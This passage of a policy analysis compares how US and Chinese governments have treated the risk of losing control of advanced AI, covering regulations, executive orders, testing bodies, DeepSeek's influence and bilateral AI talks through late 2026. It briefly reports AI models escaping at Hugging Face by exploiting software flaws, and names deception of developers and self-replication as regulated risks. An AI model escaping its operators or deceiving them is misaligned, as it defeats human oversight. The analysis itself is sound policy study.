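Qing Yuan also recommends that governments first work together on easier subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust for harder ones later, because rivalry makes a general agreement unlikely for now. This is sensible advice for diplomats who expect to have plenty of time, but it would leave the gravest risk, a danger to human survival that has already begun to show itself, until near the end.

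Matt Sheehan nevertheless called this the strongest language on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. TC260 had described AI competing with humans for control two years earlier, and the commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned human survival, but those were technical texts for specialists. This statement is new because it appeared in *Qiushi*, which the Party uses to explain its thinking to its own officials and to print Xi's speeches. An official anywhere in China who wants to raise the subject can now cite the statement.

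The sentence also wasn't stock wording that the same editors had been printing all year. Five months earlier, Yang Jianlei had written in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister journal, that AI was a new production tool without a will or values of its own, not "digital life" or an independent mind. Yang listed panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic mistakes. In July, Zhong took loss of control seriously but used it to fault American policy. Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for export controls but doesn't blame anyone for AI escaping control. Three writers are too few to show a trend, and they may simply disagree. Still, Party editors were evidently willing to print a wider range of views on this subject in November than Yang's article alone would suggest.

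The sentence was probably deliberate. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version of the essay under the name of one of its commentary columns. The editors cut most of the text, including all the recommendations, but kept the sentence on human survival word for word. Someone senior could have objected during the eleven days before the shorter version appeared.

Other readers see no change of policy. As jacquesthibs notes, some may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean only that AI is advancing and spreading very fast. The rest of the sentence, which describes AI acquiring unexpected goals along the way, fits the stronger meaning better, but the looser one is possible.

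The sceptics are right about policy so far, because the practical part of the essay repeats what Xi had already asked for. The essay matters as evidence of the concern stated in the Party press. It would also be evidence of institutional concern if regulators turned one of those red lines into a rule.

### American orders and the testing body

The United States touched on loss of control in a binding federal rule before China had described it as fully in even a voluntary text. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such a threat are help with weapons of mass destruction, help with powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

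Biden's executive order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. This threshold would apply until the Commerce Department set a better criterion. A company had to disclose its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft and the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order specifically required any results on whether a model could replicate or spread itself. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

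Self-replication appears in both countries' documents, but only the United States attached a legal duty to it, and that duty was light. The order required companies to report the tests they had run, but it did not require them to test for self-replication or let officials block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

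Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model that same day, so the Chinese breakthrough can't have been the reason. The Republican platform of 2024 had already promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The new administration could have kept the reports on self-replication and dropped the parts it disliked, but it revoked the whole order, even though neither complaint was a claim that AI can't escape control. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to undo measures that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

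The US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, continued under a different name. The Biden administration had announced it in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, and that autumn it tested models from both companies with its British counterpart. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden directed the institute to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover weapons, hacking, and whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the building of other dangerous models. The last two are close to tests for loss of control.

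In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would look for hidden flaws in foreign models and concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. The risks listed included hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

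The US AI Safety Institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is good evidence of the priorities the administration wanted to display. It is much weaker evidence of what the government could do, though people often cite it as proof that Washington gave up on AI safety. CAISI continued to test models with OpenAI and Anthropic. China's CnAISDA had "safety" in its English name but, as of mid-2025, tested no models.

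### Control in the AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 proposed measures, most of them about building data centres, removing rules and selling American technology abroad. But one short section is titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular answer.

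America's AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, systems for controlling AI and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The plan also proposes that universities join an event at which researchers would test AI systems for weaknesses, including in control.

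Someone who feared losing control of AI would want to fund this research. Safety researchers use "AI control" to mean methods of keeping a system in check even if it is trying to get round its operators. But the plan's stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. An officer who only wanted dependable weapons could also support the programme, so the section shows that the administration saw a problem with control, but not that it feared an AI takeover.

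The plan's provisions on testing and emergencies also place no duties on companies. CAISI is to work with developers to evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, which the plan identifies as cyberattacks and weapons. The cybersecurity agency is to add AI to its existing instructions for handling incidents. But the plan assigns each task to a named agency, which TC260's framework mostly does not do.

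### Government access to models in 2026

The administration's conduct changed more than its language in June 2026. That month, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework under which the government can access the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, whatever the order says. That seems right, because a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best models will not treat the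 next request as optional.

The officials' fears are harder to establish. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so their use suggests a concern about misuse or theft. But officials may have had some other reason and picked the quickest power available. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Government testers may therefore now check whether a model can copy itself or evade its operators, but it is equally possible that they check only for hacking and weapons.

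The most explicit binding rule on loss of control in either country is California's law on frontier models, passed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law is evidence of what California's legislators feared, but the White House did not welcome such laws, and Trump issued an order against state regulation in December 2025.

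The table groups the measures by legal force, so that guidance stands next to guidance and binding rules next to binding rules.

| Measure | Reporting duties | Pre-release testing | Named loss-of-control scenario | Emergency plan | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: TC260 framework, 2024 and 2025 | Providers "should" report incidents | Developers "should" test; no specific test for loss of control | Yes: self-replication, seeking power, and a sudden leap since 2025 | Recommends plans and drills, and circuit breakers since 2025 | None |
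| US: AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None for companies | CAISI to evaluate models with developers' help | No, but proposes research on control | Adds AI to existing instructions for cyber incidents | None for companies |
| China: agent guidelines, May 2026 | None known | None known | Only "operational loss of control" in a list | Developers to be able to block an agent and recover | Official guidance, below a regulation |
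| US: early-access order, June 2026 | Access to models up to 30 days before release | Government can test in that period | None known | None known | Voluntary on paper |
| China: generative AI measures, 2023 | Registration with the regulator | Compulsory security assessment, mostly of content | No | Providers must stop and report illegal content | Binding |
| US: Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Training plans, protection of models and test results | Not required | Yes: evading human control by deception | None for a runaway model | Binding until revoked |
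| US: Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | None known | Worked as an emergency stop | Binding on one company |
| California: frontier model law, 2025 | Critical incidents within 15 days | Developers must publish how they assess risks | Yes: injury or death from loss of control, and deception of the developer | Developers must publish how they respond to incidents | Binding |

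### Strict supervision without much talk of danger

The Trump administration rarely mentions loss of control, but judged by what developers had to do, it supervised frontier models more strictly in the summer of 2026 than the Biden administration ever did. Biden's officials, who mentioned the danger more often, wrote it into a legal definition and asked developers for reports. Trump's officials made a company take two models off the market.

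Since 2023, China's regulator has decided which chatbots the public may use, and it can refuse a model before launch. Washington did nothing comparable until years later. Chinese officials have at least as much power over releases as American officials do. But China uses that power for censorship, while the United States probably uses its power to address hacking, weapons and foreign access.

Checks designed for another risk can still reduce the chance of losing control of AI. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the models escaped by finding and exploiting software flaws, so a government tester who measures how well a model hacks also learns something about how easily it could get out. American testing is useful in this way, but China's assessment of political content is less useful because testers can learn very little from a model's answers about national unity about what it would do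 with access to a server.

Both governments can delay AI releases and could use that power to require a test for self-replication. Chinese regulators could add the test to an assessment that companies already have to pass, and TC260 has described the scenario to test for. American officials have better testers than their Chinese counterparts and, since June 2026, have been able to make companies delay releases. Neither national government is known to require such a test.

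## Whether DeepSeek changed how each side saw the risk

Explanations of what changed in Washington and Beijing in early 2025 often centre on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that began as a small start-up connected to a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that it said had cost only $5.6 million to train, according to Quartz. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best models in the world. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power could download and run them.

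In the usual account of the American reaction, officials learned from R1 that their lead was small and dropped safety to compete. The usual account of the Chinese reaction has two conflicting versions. In one, Chinese leaders concluded from R1 that they had caught up and could therefore give more attention to risk. In the other, they concluded that AI could revive a weak economy, which gave them a reason to stop talking about risk. Singer and colleagues saw signs of both in June 2025. They wrote that since R1, China had put more weight on AI as a source of economic growth and had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

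The claim that DeepSeek changed how each side saw the risk can't be disproved if both more and less talk of safety count as evidence for it. The timing of the change is a better test, and by that test DeepSeek played a fairly small part.

### What R1 came too late to cause

The table covers November 2024 to July 2025. The last column is a judgment about timing, not proof of what anyone had in mind.

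| Date | Event | Could DeepSeek have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI | No |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3. It and 16 other Chinese companies sign a pledge on AI *anquan* | R1 could not have caused the pledge, and V3 is very unlikely to have |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. Liang Wenfeng meets Li Qiang. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order | V3 may explain Liang's invitation. The repeal: no |
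| 21 January | Ding Xuexiang speaks at Davos | Very unlikely |
| 23 January | Trump orders a review of policies that hold back American AI | Very unlikely |
| 27 January | American shares fall, and Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" | Yes |
| February | CnAISDA launches in Paris, and Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" there | The launch: no. Vance's tone: perhaps |
| 17 February | Xi meets private entrepreneurs, including Liang | Liang's presence: yes. The meeting: perhaps |
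| April | Xi tells the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented" risks | Possibly |
| July | Trump publishes his AI Action Plan, and Li calls for global rules on AI | Possibly, in part |

R1 came out around noon in Beijing on 20 January, and Liang left immediately afterwards for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, where Li was holding a symposium on the government's annual work report (Geopolitechs). Liang must have been invited before R1 came out, so V3 is a more likely reason for the invitation, although Singer and colleagues describe the meeting as a result of R1. Liang was the only guest from a company that makes language models. The others included bankers and a champion gymnast, so this was a general consultation and not an emergency meeting about AI.

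R1 appeared late in the evening of 19 January, Washington time, about 13 hours before Trump took office. American markets did not react until 27 January, when they lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, thought the new administration had been as surprised as investors were. If so, DeepSeek can't have been the reason Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. Nor can it have been the reason for his own order of 23 January, which did not name any policy that hindered AI (Fortune (2025)).

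Vice-Premier Ding spoke at Davos a day after R1 appeared, which was too soon for the model to have changed what he said about AI, though he may have known about V3. CnAISDA's founders had been at work for more than a year. Chinese planners also mentioned AI safety in documents on emergencies and technical standards that winter. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, lists these among the main developments of January to March 2025. National plans usually take months to draft and approve, so officials had probably started on most of these documents before they heard of R1.

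### Washington's earlier reasons to race

Trump gave his best-known response to DeepSeek in a speech to House Republicans in Miami on the evening of 27 January. In the official transcript, on the government archive govinfo, he sounds less alarmed than he did in the headlines. He first boasted about revoking Biden's "destructive" regulations. Then he said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method. Nobody really knew whether the reports were true, he said, but he viewed the news "as a positive" because American companies could save money the same way. Between these remarks, he used the phrase "wake-up call" to tell industry to concentrate on winning.

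He did not mention any danger from the model itself. Someone who feared losing control of AI might have pointed out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The next day, Scott Singer wrote in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that as Chinese models improved, the risk grew that one of them would be powerful enough to cause harm around the world. He added that users could easily get around the safeguards on an earlier DeepSeek model, which had reportedly given one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

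Trump had decided to repeal Biden's order long before DeepSeek became prominent. He told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform the following July. The platform's two-sentence passage on AI does not mention China. It says the party supports replacing the order with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

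The argument about China came partly from Trump's supporters in the technology industry. That same month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said he was worried that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves" with regulation "while China lights up on this". His partner Ben Horowitz said the two had discussed the Republican proposals with Trump over dinner (Fortune (2024)). David Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Sacks was using DeepSeek to defend a decision Trump had already made, and his argument was at least six months old.

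American fears of losing an AI race with China are older still. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. By 2024, Andreessen's firm had paid for a website warning that a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

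Transformer argues convincingly that the companies lobbied because they wanted contracts, investment and lighter regulation. It is harder to show that their lobbying changed what officials believed, because officials could also read the Chinese plan. Some people who spoke of a race were also not trying to avoid safety rules. Several members of Biden's administration wanted to restrict chip sales because they thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic warns about losing control of AI, also argued for tighter chip controls. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder supported some of the groups that shaped Biden's policy.) Biden's officials therefore took the race very seriously while also writing safety rules. The main change in Washington in 2025 was that it dropped its focus on safety,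 since it was already focused on competition.

Two months before R1 came out, a commission that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China proposed a race to AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, and the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, which puts it at the front of the queue for supplies. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, whose contents were current to 11 October 2024, before DeepSeek had released even V3.

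The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to what most researchers mean by AGI. Yet they set no condition that such a system be controllable or tested first. The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation reflects the views of a group of well-connected people rather than the government's intentions. But one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, later joined Trump's State Department as an under secretary. Another, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in February 2025, a week after the fall in share prices, that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". DeepSeek had made his case easier to argue, but he had already voted for the recommendation the previous autumn.

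DeepSeek did have some effect in Washington. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it prompted legislators and companies to demand tighter controls on chip exports, and in spring 2025 the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had been selling to China. Mintz also thought that DeepSeek called Trump's hands-off approach to AI into question, which suggests that in January 2025 it wasn't obvious how he would respond. The administration took DeepSeek's R1 model as a reason for less federal oversight of powerful models, though it could have taken it as a reason for more.

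The election did far more than DeepSeek to change the American position. If R1 had never appeared, Trump would still have revoked Biden's order. Vance would probably have given much the same speech in Paris, since he was already complaining about "preemptive overregulation" at a Senate hearing in July 2024. If Kamala Harris had won, the government would presumably have kept requiring safety reports, even as R1 added to the pressure to compete. DeepSeek made the administration's talk of a race more urgent and gave officials a good example to cite.

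### Control and growth in Chinese policy

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Matt Sheehan set out the fullest theory of how DeepSeek might have affected Beijing. They argue that the Party wants both control and growth from technology, and that the balance depends on how strong its leaders think the country is. That judgment rests on how Chinese AI compares with American AI and how well the economy is doing. When leaders feel weak, they loosen the rules so that companies can grow, and they tighten them when they feel strong.

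Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras. In the "Go-Go Era", which lasted until early 2020, China thought it was catching up, regulators mostly left AI companies alone, and investment surged. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote the first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

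OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed Chinese leaders that they were behind after all. The economy was also in trouble, with growth falling to about 3 percent in 2022 and youth unemployment passing 21 percent the following June. This began the "Catch-Up Era", and the clearest example of the theory comes from its first months. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule that would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version three months later was much softer. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in the title "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

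R1 began what Singer and Sheehan call the "Crossroads Era". Chinese leaders felt strong in AI again, which by itself should have led to tighter control. But the economy was still weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in the first quarter of 2025. Singer and Sheehan thought the two factors favored opposite policies for the first time since 2017. They did not predict which would prevail, but they expected leaders to want tighter control again and to act on that more if the economy improved.

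Chinese authorities had shown some early signs of wanting tighter control over AI. Officials in DeepSeek's home province were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports. In March 2025 regulators adopted new rules on labelling AI-generated content.

The theory explains a lot, but it is based on only three turning points, and some details don't fit well. Growth was only 2.3 percent in 2020, when the crackdown began, and didn't recover until the following year. The economy was growing steadily at around 6.5 percent in the Go-Go Era, when the state controlled AI least. In both cases, confidence in Chinese technology seems to have mattered more than growth did.

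The theory has a bigger problem explaining concern about losing control of AI, because "control" in Singer and Sheehan's account mostly means the Party's control over companies and information. Fining Alibaba or requiring labels on deepfakes addresses a different worry from a model copying itself to another server. Singer and Sheehan treat the safety of the most advanced AI as a rising concern after R1, citing the companies' pledge, CnAISDA and Xi's April speech. But the pledge came before R1, and CnAISDA resulted mostly from work done before R1.

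Chinese interest in loss of control grew during the Catch-Up Era, when, according to this theory, leaders felt weak and should have cared least. China sent representatives to Bletchley Park in 2023, and scientists close to the government began to warn about catastrophic risks. But the Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks of May 2024 consisted mainly of diplomats with other priorities. Singer and Sheehan describe progress before 2025 as slow and largely limited to experts.

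### Chinese policy since R1

Chinese policy in 2025 and 2026 has favoured growth, with limited additional controls. Xi met private entrepreneurs four weeks after R1's release, with Li and Ding present, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025). Liang attended but was not one of the six executives who spoke. Analysts called the meeting a symbolic end to the crackdown on technology companies, although officials had stopped the harshest measures years earlier (Fortune). Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* reported that Li invited another AI founder to his annual symposium in January 2026. The government has also continued its "AI+" campaign. The leadership launched it in December 2024, before R1, but DeepSeek gave provinces and state companies a cheap model to use.

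Regulators have added rules in the same period, including the guidelines on agents of May 2026, but no AI company is known to have suffered anything like what happened to Ant Group. This mixture roughly fits what Singer and Sheehan's theory predicts for a confident leadership with a weak economy. It is only weak support for the theory, because confidence and a weak economy push policy in opposite directions, and almost any mixture would have fitted.

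Since R1, observers have been expecting China to ban the release of open-weight models. A ban would have been a clearer sign that leaders had put control first, but none had come by August 2026, when Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, examined why in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026). He thinks officials feel secure about dissent because few people could run a top model privately and then reach a large audience without the state noticing. Open models also win China goodwill and customers abroad. Officials had evidently judged the risks of recent releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable, though Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or biological threat could change their minds.

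Webster also suggests that observers who keep asking when Beijing will clamp down may be relying on a wrong theory of Chinese politics. He thinks American scholars did the same when they kept asking why China had not become a democracy.

One of Webster's explanations comes from Chinese experts, who have told him that if advanced AI starts to behave in dangerous and unexpected ways, the Americans will probably see it first, because Chinese models are about six months behind. Chinese officials would then have time to stop a release. On this reasoning, Chinese leaders have less reason to worry while their country is behind, and should worry more as the gap closes, since they would have less warning. R1 could therefore have increased concern in Beijing without making anyone more confident. This would fit Xi's stronger language in 2026, but so would several other explanations, including the behaviour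 of the models.

DeepSeek's success may have made Chinese companies quieter about risk. Singer and Sheehan expected that firms under closer official attention would be less willing to decide their own approach to safety. Chang and Hsiao wrote in DIGITIMES Asia in September 2025 that DeepSeek had reportedly assessed its models for extreme risks but had not published the results, and that experts attributed such discretion to official sensitivity about AI. The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* criticizes DeepSeek for later releasing its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing, and says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. This is weak evidence that success gave China a reason to stop talking about safety, since it concerns companies rather than leaders and DeepSeek said little publicly even before its success.

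DeepSeek caused somewhat more of the change in Beijing than in Washington, but still not most of it. It restored Chinese leaders' confidence in their own industry and sped up a campaign they had already begun. It probably also helped put AI on the Politburo's agenda in April 2025, though no outsider can check that. It can't explain why official concern about losing control of AI first appeared, because TC260 described AI seizing control from humans in September 2024, when Chinese leaders still thought they were behind.

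## What the two governments have agreed in talks

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit the technology. In cases where it is known which side pressed for a safety measure, it was usually the United States. This counts somewhat against the claim that Chinese leaders worry more, although the Chinese often had reasons to hold back that had little to do with AI.

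Requests in a negotiation are usually better evidence of concern than speeches, because negotiating time is scarce and a government that asks for something may have to give something in return.

### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Camp and Bachman (2025) judged the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

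Two technology officials led the American side, Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology. A diplomat led the Chinese side, Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. China's ministries for science and industry, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

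That inference agrees with Singer and Sheehan's complaint that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats with other priorities. The delegation's makeup is only weak evidence against Chinese concern in 2024, because the foreign ministry normally leads China's talks with other governments and the internet regulator also attended. Four months later, a committee that the regulator oversees described AI seizing control.

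The agenda was broad, and neither side got much of what it wanted. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement and would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. Afterwards both governments called the discussion constructive, but each had also raised complaints. The White House raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither complaint was about losing control of AI. That August, American and Chinese officials discussed a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

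### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Camp and Bachman consider this the most significant result of the AI talks.

China had been the reluctant side. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. Before the 2023 California meeting, press reports predicted a joint American and Chinese pledge, but the leaders agreed only to talk. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment. That September, China attended a conference on military AI in Seoul but did not endorse its closing document, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons and which about 60 countries supported. The statement came a year after the California meeting.

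Beijing's reluctance probably had more to do with nuclear weapons than with AI. China has long avoided negotiating over its nuclear forces with the United States, which has a much larger arsenal, and argues that its promise never to use nuclear weapons first is more important. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders could have feared losing control of AI and still refused to discuss nuclear weapons. But the delay suggests that, until late 2024, they weren't worried enough about AI in nuclear command to make an exception.

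The statement also required very little of either side. Neither was known to be planning to let AI decide whether to launch missiles, and the statement includes no way to check compliance. It reduces the danger of military escalation more than the danger of losing control of AI, though a system that escaped its operators would be far more dangerous if it could also launch missiles.

### Beijing, May 2026

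In April 2025 Camp and Bachman noted that the new Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. They recommended putting AI at the top of the agenda for a leaders' summit, which they thought could produce symbolic announcements or further dialogue.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to hold talks on AI between the two governments. The Chinese foreign ministry announced it on 19 May, a few days after he left, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, said the two countries needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but he didn't name a risk. Trump had told reporters on the flight home only that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", so neither government had explained what the dialogue was meant to prevent. The specialists in DigiChina's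 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were cautious about how much the new channels would achieve.

Chinese observers were at least as interested in chips. Fudan University's analysis of AI at the summit begins with American export controls and the debate over whether Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, would join the delegation. His name was missing from the White House's first list of 16 business leaders. China had raised the same controls in Geneva. Even if its leaders aren't afraid of AI, they have an obvious reason to want regular talks about it, because they can use the talks to ask for chips.

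### Washington, September 2026

The first exchange under the new arrangement took place four months later, during trade talks in the United States. On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the talks, held the weekend before the summit, to push for a channel for the governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

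The Americans had moved the subject from technology specialists to the Treasury. If sending diplomats to Geneva suggests that China was less concerned, then having tariff negotiators handle the AI talks suggests the same about both governments. But Bessent is far more senior than anyone who went to Geneva, and he spent some of his limited time on the incident channel.

Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit that week. The White House published its account late on 25 September as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese text the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

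| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
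| Change of name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two texts are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together and disagreed about one term. Both mention benefits alongside risks, and neither mentions human control, although Xi had publicly called for it during the visit.

The dispute over the name has little to do with how dangerous AI is. According to The Korea Times, Trump wants all American government documents to use "super intelligence" because it is "much more accurate" and "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He was trying to make the technology sound more impressive. But the American government now has no separate name for the systems that researchers fear most, so an "SI incident" could be a chatbot giving out bank details or a model copying itself to a foreign server. The Chinese name also describes the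 talks better, since "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could easily make people think the two governments meet to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

The incident channel was the summit's only new measure on AI, because the leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what a government would have to disclose. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, for example, was close to the kind of event such a channel should cover. But no Chinese system was known to be affected, so an American official could reasonably have decided that Beijing didn't need to know.

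Trump refused to go further. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump considered the Department of Justice the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company after its model has done harm, but they can't help much if nobody can stop the model. Xi is not known to have asked Trump for any specific limit, and neither leader proposed a slowdown, which several American AI companies were then debating.

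### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the China–US AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) ("When will the China–US AI dialogue first meet? The foreign ministry responds").

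Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and that he expected each side to tell the other what works best when developers test a powerful model ahead of its launch, and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The exchange on testing would be the most useful result for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because Chinese regulators could learn from more experienced American testers. Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a more ordinary diplomatic aim.

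A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced a separate November meeting of the dialogue or named any participants.

There are three possible explanations: officials met quietly, they missed the deadline, or both governments counted the conversation between Trump and Xi on 19 November as the exchange, which is how The Korea Times had read the American wording in September. Quiet talks seem the least likely. The Chinese commerce ministry announced the first AI exchange in September, and on the day of the summit it announced that the new Board of Trade, another product of the year's summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.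 It would probably have mentioned a second AI exchange too.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

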